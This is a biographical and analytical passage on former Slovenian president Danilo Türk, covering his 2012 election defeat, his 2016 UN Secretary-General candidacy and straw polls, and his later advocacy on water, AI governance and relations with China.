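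After a failed first round, the president may make another nomination, but so may a party group or any ten members of the Assembly. Türk first asked the parties to consider a banker, Marko Voljč, without success. Meanwhile, Janša formed a coalition of five parties with 50 seats. On 25 January Türk announced that he would nominate nobody. The Slovenia Times' *Let the Parties Decide* reported that he expected the five parties to nominate Janša but would not do so himself because he did not regard Janša as a fully legitimate candidate. Prosecutors had charged Janša with accepting bribes over a 2006 contract to buy armoured vehicles from the Finnish company Patria, and his trial had begun in September 2011. The parties nominated Janša, and the Assembly elected him on 28 January.

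Türk had the right to abstain, since a second nomination was optional. His reason, that the candidate was on trial, was easier to dispute. Lawyers consulted by the press agency STA for *No Formal Barriers to Electing PM Who Faces Court Procedure* (2012) saw no formal obstacle to such a nomination, and a defendant is innocent until convicted. Türk could reply that a president is free to set a higher standard for his own nominee than the law sets for holding office. The political blogger pengovsky (2012), in *Janša 2.0*, read the refusal as a possible first move in a re-election campaign. Türk also continued to call Janković a suitable candidate after the Assembly had rejected him, which made it harder to present the refusal as neutral.

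A court convicted Janša in 2013, and he spent about six months in prison before the Constitutional Court ordered his release and then, in 2015, overturned the conviction. The case lapsed before a retrial. In January 2013, shortly after Türk left office, Slovenia's anti-corruption commission reported that both Janša and Janković had failed to declare their assets properly. Türk's refusal had not kept Janša out of office, even briefly, and for the rest of his term Türk had to work with a prime minister whose legitimacy he had publicly questioned.

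### Defeat in 2012

Türk began the 2012 campaign as the clear favourite, with up to 70 per cent support. He had counted on the backing of the Social Democrats, who had supported him in 2007. But Pahor, who had just lost the party leadership, announced his own candidacy without consulting the party, and its new leaders felt obliged to support him. Türk ran again as an independent, with the approval of Positive Slovenia. The SDS and another governing party, New Slovenia, nominated Milan Zver, a member of the European Parliament.

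In the first round on 11 November Pahor won 40 per cent, Türk 36 and Zver 24. Three weeks later Pahor won the run-off by about 67 per cent to 33. Turnout was 42.41 per cent, a record low for a presidential election. Türk received 231,971 votes, fewer than in the first round of 2007, when he had six opponents.

Writing in Baltic Worlds, Deželan blamed Türk's defeat mainly on the campaign. He described how Pahor spent a day at a time working as a hairdresser, a dustman or a forester. Many people laughed, but it got him noticed. Türk, by his account, kept the reserve of a statesman and reacted mildly when his lead shrank. Most of Türk's supporters expected him to resist the Janša government's austerity measures openly, but he hesitated and talked about unity, which was already Pahor's theme. By the run-off Türk had become sharper, but Slovenians were protesting in the streets against the whole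 political elite. As the incumbent, with prominent supporters from the old regime's elite, he was badly placed to benefit from the protests.

The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia Elects New President* gave more weight to Pahor's message of cross-party cooperation, which he contrasted with Türk's "perceived divisiveness". One explanation makes Türk too mild and the other too combative, but the voting figures are consistent with both. Pahor's and Zver's first-round shares add up to 64 per cent, close to what Pahor won in the second round, while Türk's share fell by about three points. The simplest reading is that Zver's voters went to Pahor or stayed at home, and that hardly any voted for Türk. The quarrels over Huda Jama, Ertl and Janša's nomination would explain that well, but they do not explain why Türk was already behind Pahor in the first round. Deželan's criticism of the campaign is a more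 convincing explanation for that.

### How the UN chooses a Secretary-General

Türk announced in December 2013 that he would run for UN Secretary-General, and Slovenia's government endorsed him the next month. The formal nomination followed on 3 February 2016. By then Pahor supported him too. The centre-right opposition did not, because it considered him too divisive, according to STA's *Slovenia fails to get new UN sec-gen* (2016).

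Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The recommendation needs nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member. In 1946 the Assembly decided that the Council should preferably recommend only one candidate, which left the Assembly little choice but to agree. For decades governments put names forward informally, with no public list of candidates.

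In September 2015 the Assembly adopted a resolution that made the early stages of the selection more open. *The UN Secretary-General Selection and Appointment Process* (2017), published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Governments nominated thirteen candidates, the largest field ever. Seven were women, and nine came from Eastern Europe, the only regional group that had never supplied a Secretary-General. Each candidate submitted a statement of aims and then had a two-hour public hearing before the Assembly, speaking for ten minutes and answering questions for the rest. People in more than 70 countries sent in over 1,500 questions, and a committee picked a few for each hearing. Türk's hearing was on 13 April 2016.

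The Security Council carried out its part of the selection in private. Its members met each candidate for an hour but never discussed the candidates' merits together. They then held straw polls, informal secret ballots in which each member marked every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A member could encourage as many candidates as it liked. In the first five polls, all the ballot papers looked the same, so they did not show whether a "discourage" vote came from a permanent member, which could veto the candidate. In the sixth, the permanent members used red papers.

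The Council did not publish the results. Its president told each candidate's ambassador the candidate's score and the highest and lowest scores in the field, but the full figures usually reached the press first, which embarrassed diplomats still waiting for the official version. The UN has kept most of this procedure. Candidates to succeed António Guterres, who won in 2016, had their first public hearings in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The National's *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief* (2026) reported that the Council destroyed the ballots after its vote in August.

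### Cholera in Haiti

The hardest question Türk faced in public was about cholera in Haiti. UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought the disease to the country in 2010, when untreated waste from their base got into a river, and the epidemic killed close to 10,000 people. The UN refused to compensate the victims and claimed legal immunity when they sued.

When the *New York Times* asked Türk in April 2016 whether the victims should receive compensation, he did not say yes, but said he hoped the UN would give them "a fair process and an effective remedy". The phrase "effective remedy" comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to provide one to anyone whose rights they violate. Türk had served on the committee that monitors the covenant, so he was holding the UN to the standard it applies to governments.

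At his hearing, the delegate of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines asked how high a priority this would be. Türk defended the UN's immunity, but said there were other ways to achieve a fair process and that discussions already under way between the Secretariat and member states would lead to one. When reporters pressed him afterwards about these discussions, he said they were informal and he did not have full knowledge of them, but that "this story is not closed".

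That summer 37 human rights organisations asked the candidates to sign a pledge to provide remedies for the cholera victims and act against sexual abuse by peacekeepers. Türk expressed support for their efforts, writing "It is abundantly clear where my heart is," and repeated that he was committed to fairness for the victims and to speedy, credible investigations of abuse. But he said he could not make formal pledges.

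Türk's caution had some merit, because a Secretary-General cannot pay compensation without money from member states. He was also seeking the votes of the governments that would have to provide much of it. But the organisations were asking for a commitment to act, which was within a Secretary-General's power, and his refusal left victims with no way to hold him to his words. In December 2016 the outgoing Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to Haitians and announced a plan for about $400 million in aid. Member states contributed only a small part of it, so Türk's doubts about the value of a promise had some basis.

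### The six straw polls

Türk came second in the first straw poll, one "encourage" vote behind Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal who had led the UN refugee agency for ten years. Türk lost four of his "encourage" votes within two weeks, and his support never recovered.

| Straw poll, 2016 | Türk: encourage / discourage / no opinion | Guterres: encourage / discourage / no opinion |
|---|---|---|
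| 21 July | 11 / 2 / 2 | 12 / 0 / 3 |
| 5 August | 7 / 5 / 3 | 11 / 2 / 2 |
| 29 August | 5 / 6 / 4 | 11 / 3 / 1 |
| 9 September | 7 / 6 / 2 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| 26 September | 7 / 7 / 1 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| 5 October | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 0 / 2 |

Part of Türk's fall in support in August followed a general trend. The freelance writer Sarah Frankel, in *UN secretary-general race*, calculated that Council members cast 23 per cent fewer "encourage" votes in the second poll than in the first, and 64 per cent more "discourage" votes. At those rates, Türk would have received eight or nine "encourage" votes and three "discourage" votes. He received seven and five, so he did slightly worse than the trend.

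Early in 2017 Security Council Report interviewed 27 diplomats and other participants, many of whom found the results baffling. Most thought that the first poll, in which no member knew how the others would vote, was the best measure of members' real opinions of the candidates. They believed that members voted more tactically in later polls to help their favourites. On this view, Türk's eleven votes in July showed sincere but weak support from governments that found him acceptable, few of which wanted him enough to keep supporting him once they saw that Guterres or another candidate they preferred had a chance. This explanation fits the vote counts, but nobody can check it because the ballots were secret.

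In the 5 October vote, four of the five permanent members, who used red ballots, discouraged Türk and one encouraged him. No other candidate had as many potential vetoes. Of the ten elected members, four encouraged him, four discouraged him and two expressed no opinion.

If four of the five permanent members of the Security Council opposed Türk, they must have included at least two of the three Western powers and at least one of Russia and China, so the opposition crossed the Council's usual division. Sergei Lavrov, who had argued against Türk in the Council over Kosovo, was Russia's foreign minister by 2016, but an old grudge would not fully explain the result.

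Guterres was the only candidate with at least nine votes and no potential veto. The Council recommended him by acclamation on 6 October, and the General Assembly appointed him a week later.

Türk congratulated Guterres and told the Slovenian press agency that his own candidacy had been credible. The Slovenia Times' *Türk passed over for UN top job as Guterres picked* reported that he believed the permanent members had wanted to settle the matter quickly, and that he hinted the conduct of the Eastern European states would need discussing. Those states had not united behind anyone, but the region's nine candidates could not split its vote in the ordinary sense, because a Council member was free to encourage all nine. A single Eastern European candidate might have made the region's claim harder to ignore, but it would have had to be someone other than Türk, because four permanent members opposed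 him.

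## Club de Madrid, UN advisory work and the governance of AI, 2013–2026

The presidency, which Türk left in December 2012, was his last office with the power to make decisions. As a former head of state he could still convene meetings, join expert panels and sign appeals, but only governments could act on them, and the effects of such appeals are hard to trace. Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers, lists four commentaries under Türk's name, written alone or with others. In July 2022 he joined José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste, and others in urging the G20 governments to organise a response to food insecurity and debt. That September he joined Joyce Banda, a former president of Malawi, and others in asking governments to support a new initiative for funding schools in developing countries.

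### Water and peace

In November 2015, less than three months before Slovenia nominated Türk for Secretary-General, fifteen governments launched a panel on water and peace, with Türk as chairman. Its fifteen members served in a personal capacity and had two years to produce a report. They met in Geneva, Dakar, San José and Amman, and for each meeting a composer from the region wrote one movement of a *Symphony for Water and Peace*. In November 2016, about six weeks after Guterres's appointment, Türk returned to the Security Council to brief it on the panel's work. It was the Council's first debate on water, peace and security. Senegal had called it, and 69 states took part.

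The Global High-Level Panel on Water and Peace published *A Matter of Survival* in September 2017. The panel found that states had agreements on only five of the about 400 underground water reserves that cross national borders. It also warned that armed forces were increasingly attacking waterworks or using water as a weapon.

The panel's main financial proposal was a "Blue Fund" for dams, irrigation systems and other works that neighbouring countries build together. Joint projects take longer to negotiate than national ones and can look riskier to lenders. To offset this, the fund would subsidise interest, pay preparation and insurance costs and match other grants. The panel also wanted a place where governments could discuss a project before formal negotiations began, while they could still change the plans cheaply. The fund was a sensible idea, but it needed donors, and the panel could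 only appeal for contributions.

Two other recommendations were followed by related action. The Geneva Water Hub, the panel's secretariat, took on the Global Observatory for Water and Peace, which the panel had proposed to connect existing organisations and assist governments. The panel had also asked the Security Council to consider a resolution protecting water installations in all the conflicts on its agenda. In April 2021 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2573, which covers drinking water installations and other things civilians need to survive. Vietnam led the work on the resolution, and the panel's influence on it is uncertain.

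### President of Club de Madrid

Türk joined Club de Madrid in 2013. The organisation grew out of a 2001 conference in Madrid and now has more than 100 members from over 70 countries. It is a non-profit that relies on public grants, project partners and private donors. Its members bring experience and contacts, but they cannot commit the governments they once led.

According to Club de Madrid, its general assembly elected Türk president in October 2019 for the 2020–2022 term, and he remained in the post until 2025. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, succeeded him. Türk now sits on the board of directors. The president represents the Club and presides over its gatherings, while a secretary general runs the office. Türk therefore had influence mostly through what he chose to emphasise at conferences.

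In October 2021 the Club held a three-day conference, "Rethinking Democracy", with nearly 50 partner organisations. Its working groups dealt with the information people receive, the conduct of leaders and the strength of institutions. In *Key messages of Club de Madrid President Danilo Turk*, Türk (2021) argued that democracies could not recover well from the pandemic unless they protected fundamental rights, including against the risks of digital technology. In January 2021 he had said that the UN system needed more political authority and more money, and that the World Trade Organization needed reform. Few of the Club's members would disagree with any of this, but it is harder for governments in office to accept, because they would have to pay for a stronger UN and obey it.

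### The Social Contract for the AI Age

Türk's first recorded statements on artificial intelligence (AI) date from an online "Policy Lab" on cooperation between Europe and North America in September 2020. Club de Madrid organised it with the Boston Global Forum, a think tank chaired by former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis. Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020) summarises his remarks. Türk said that Covid-19 had accelerated the spread of AI and other digital technologies and had underlined how much countries depend on one another, so they needed stronger multilateral cooperation in building a digital future. In a session on health, he added that coordinating national health systems was the key to handling pandemics.

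The lab's final session called on world leaders to support a "Social Contract for the AI Age", which the Boston Global Forum had been developing. The contract proposes common norms for dealings among governments and companies, and compares them to TCP/IP, the technical rules that let different computer networks exchange data. Communities would control their own data, and governments would promote a "Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance". The plan for carrying this out includes a code of ethics for people who develop and use AI, a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals, and recognition by the UN and other organisations. It also includes "AIWS City", a virtual city with its own digital currency.

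The plan's main weakness is enforcement. A computer must follow TCP/IP to use the internet, but a government that ignores a norm on AI loses nothing comparable. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, raised this problem at the lab, where he called global enforcement through the UN a noble hope but said such mechanisms are very rare. The plan to monitor individuals is also hard to reconcile with the privacy that speakers at the lab wanted the contract to protect.

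The Club nonetheless concluded that it should support the Social Contract and work for a UN convention on AI. The summary does not attribute either conclusion to Türk. He came closer to endorsing the contract in his October 2021 speech, when he said the Club's efforts would contribute to the Boston Global Forum's work, including its promotion of the contract and of an international accord on AI. He called a global initiative to set norms "imperative" and wanted the governance of AI to be democratic and based on rights. He did not say which norms he meant or who should adopt them. His UN study of free expression, by contrast, had examined the conditions under which a state may limit that right.

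### The High-Level Advisory Board

In 2022 Türk's former rival Guterres appointed him to the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, co-chaired the twelve-member board. Its 2023 report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, is a joint text, so its proposals cannot be attributed to Türk alone. The report is far more specific about AI than anything he has said on his own.

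The Board proposed a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. Its model was the UN Commission on the Status of Women, which has helped to produce treaties and other standards since the 1940s. The new commission would deal with human rights online, the handling of data and access to the internet. It would also publish regular assessments of the benefits and harms of digital technology, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Companies and civil society would take part alongside states, and a task force would draft its terms of reference by 2025. A commission with these tasks would be a new institution, even if it absorbed the UN's forum on internet governance, although the Board said it wanted to focus existing efforts rather than add an institution.

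On AI, the Board warned that unregulated growth posed "massive – even existential – risks". It complained that national and regional rules differed too much, that poorer countries had little say in them and that governments were far behind companies. It wanted the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024 to agree on a timeline for a global system covering the design, development and use of AI. Governments, companies and civil society would hold dialogues to settle common definitions and standards for identifying and reducing risks. A fund could pay for research on existential risks. This was a modest request given the warning. A timeline would have committed states to a date, but the Board left the hardest matters, such as which uses to forbid and who should inspect a company's systems, to the dialogues.

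Its proposal on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, was more practical. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. The Board suggested a deadline for draft rules, after which the General Assembly, which can act by majority, would take over. However, the states most likely to object are those developing the weapons, and a majority cannot make them join a treaty. The Board also asked states to consider a worldwide ban on nuclear launches that no human controls.

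Another recommendation touched on non-intervention, Türk's old subject. The Board asked states to consider letting the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court act on digital threats to peace, including disinformation campaigns by governments. The rule against intervention forbids coercion, but disinformation works by deception, and the Board did not explain when deception amounts to coercion. Judges would need an answer before they could apply the rule.

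### What the UN set up

The Summit of the Future adopted a Global Digital Compact, which promised two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both on 26 August 2025. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), traces them to recommendations by the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Despite the similar name, that was a separate group, and Türk was not a member.

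The Scientific Panel resembles the part of the proposed commission that would have assessed the state of knowledge, though it covers only AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year, but are not supposed to prescribe policy. The Dialogue resembles the talks the Board wanted between governments, companies and civil society. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) announced a "new era of international cooperation". But according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days to facilitate discussion. It has no power to set standards, and states have not agreed on the timeline that the Board requested.

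The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Guterres told participants that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). More than three years after the Board's report, the UN had a forum for discussing such a plan and experts to inform it.

Progress on weapons was slower still. SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Guterres urged the Security Council to support a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also insisted that nuclear decisions remain with humans. In November 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, preferably by the end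 of 2025, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. By late 2026 states had still not agreed on a ban. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement fell well short of the worldwide ban that the Board had in mind.

Türk continued to speak about AI in general terms, and at the 2024 Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, he called for better and more coordinated regulation. Newsgd's *Danilo Turk* (2024) reported his view that nobody wants AI to dominate and replace human decision-making, and that Asia, as a large contributor to global growth, has every reason to work towards joint rules.

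On 23 September 2025, two days before the UN launched the Dialogue, the Club held a round table on AI in New York with RegulatingAI, an American non-profit. Türk said that discussion was needed because "not everybody has the same technical level", which was a disadvantage, and that human dignity should be central. The quotation comes from EIN Presswire's *World Leaders Call for Urgent Action on Democratic AI Governance at UNGA80* (2025), a paid press release for the organisers, who chose what to include. His first point matches the Board's complaint that poorer countries had little influence over AI rules. The second could support many policies, and it is unclear from the release's few sentences which he preferred. Löfven, who also took part, warned more pointedly that AI was already concentrating power.

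### China

The Social Contract for the AI Age appealed to an alliance of democracies. Türk has also spent years arguing for closer cooperation with China. According to *斯洛文尼亚前总统续聘中国智库研究员* (直欣, 2017), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he became a senior fellow of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing, on 16 June 2015, and was the first former head of state to be a fellow of a Chinese think tank. In July 2017 the institute renewed the fellowship for two years, with the possibility of making it permanent afterwards.

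At the renewal, Türk called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, the most realistic major project for promoting international development. He thought the G20 and the IMF had not led the world economy well after the financial crisis. He also wanted the initiative to pay more attention to water infrastructure, a suggestion in line with the report his panel was about to publish.

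In January 2021 the institute launched the Chinese edition of his book *A World Transformed*. Global Times' *A world transformed explored in new book* (2021) includes part of his talk. Türk argued that several models of development now compete, that they can do so peacefully, and that China's rise had been peaceful and good for the world. He credited China with ending extreme poverty at home and saw no way to limit global warming without it. He also said that technologies such as AI required new policies and laws, and presented the rule of law as a basis for China's relations with other countries.

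In that last argument, Türk mentioned human rights treaties that China and European states have ratified and now have to implement. This leaves an important gap, because China has ratified the covenant on economic and social rights but has never ratified the one on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998. Türk once served on the committee that monitors the second covenant, and in 1989 he had argued that people need those rights to control their state. Türk also cited the effort to agree a code of conduct for the South China Sea as an example of why rules matter. An international tribunal had rejected much of China's claim to that sea in 2016, and China refused to accept the ruling.

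In an interview with China News Service in October 2024, Türk said he had no reason to expect a clash between Western and Chinese civilisation, and he welcomed China's three "global initiatives", on development, security and civilisation. He called human rights an important achievement but said that people had abused them, including by misinterpreting them for political struggle. Governments do invoke human rights selectively, but his remedy, a broader framework based on civilisation, could also give a government grounds to reject criticism as foreign to its culture. In Geneva he had warned against ranking one group of rights above another, and such a framework would need a safeguard against that too.

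In 2014 the Club founded the Imperial Springs International Forum with an Australian–Chinese friendship association, a Chinese organisation for friendship with foreign countries, and the governments of Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou. Club de Madrid's *Global Leaders Call for Renewed Multilateralism and Joint Solutions at ISIF 2025* (2025) reported that participants in December 2025 called for shared safety principles and compatible standards for AI. Closing the meeting as the Club's president, Türk said the world needed places for dialogue despite its divisions. There is a good case for including China in talks on AI, since rules made without one of the leading producers would have limited effect. It is less clear whether a forum that Chinese authorities helped found is also a good place to criticise them.

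Türk made his most one-sided statement after leaving the Club's presidency, at a Renmin University seminar on 26 August 2026 about how the world sees China. According to the institute's transcript, *斯洛文尼亚前总统:我建议欧洲人多来中国看看*, he described Chinese foreign policy as "steady, peaceful, cooperative, and non-confrontational" and American policy as often erratic. His example was President Trump's demand for Greenland, and he said that China had done nothing of the sort. The criticism of Trump was fair, since Greenland belongs to an ally. But China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and its coastguard has used water cannon against Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. Türk also said that Europe had lived for years in an "ideological cloud" of suspicion about China, which tourism could help to remove. Tourists can see China's cities and technology for themselves, but they learn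 little about its foreign policy that way.

Two months earlier, *Demokracija*, a right-wing Slovenian weekly close to Janša's party, had attacked these ties. Blažič (2026), in *"Tretjerazredni" Danilo Türk, trojanski konj kitajskih komunistov v Evropi in Sloveniji?*, reproduced an opinion piece from the website Nova24TV that portrayed Türk as a Trojan horse for China's communists. The piece used this portrayal to explain why, in a March interview on Slovenian television, he had called the American and Israeli attack on Iran a form of aggression and said that nothing justified the use of force. It objected that he had ignored Iran's nuclear ambitions and its support for armed groups.

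That objection is open to debate, but Türk's legal view need not come from any connection to China, since many lawyers without one apply the UN Charter's ban on force in the same way. His own speeches of March 1999 are more awkward for him, because in them he defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorised.
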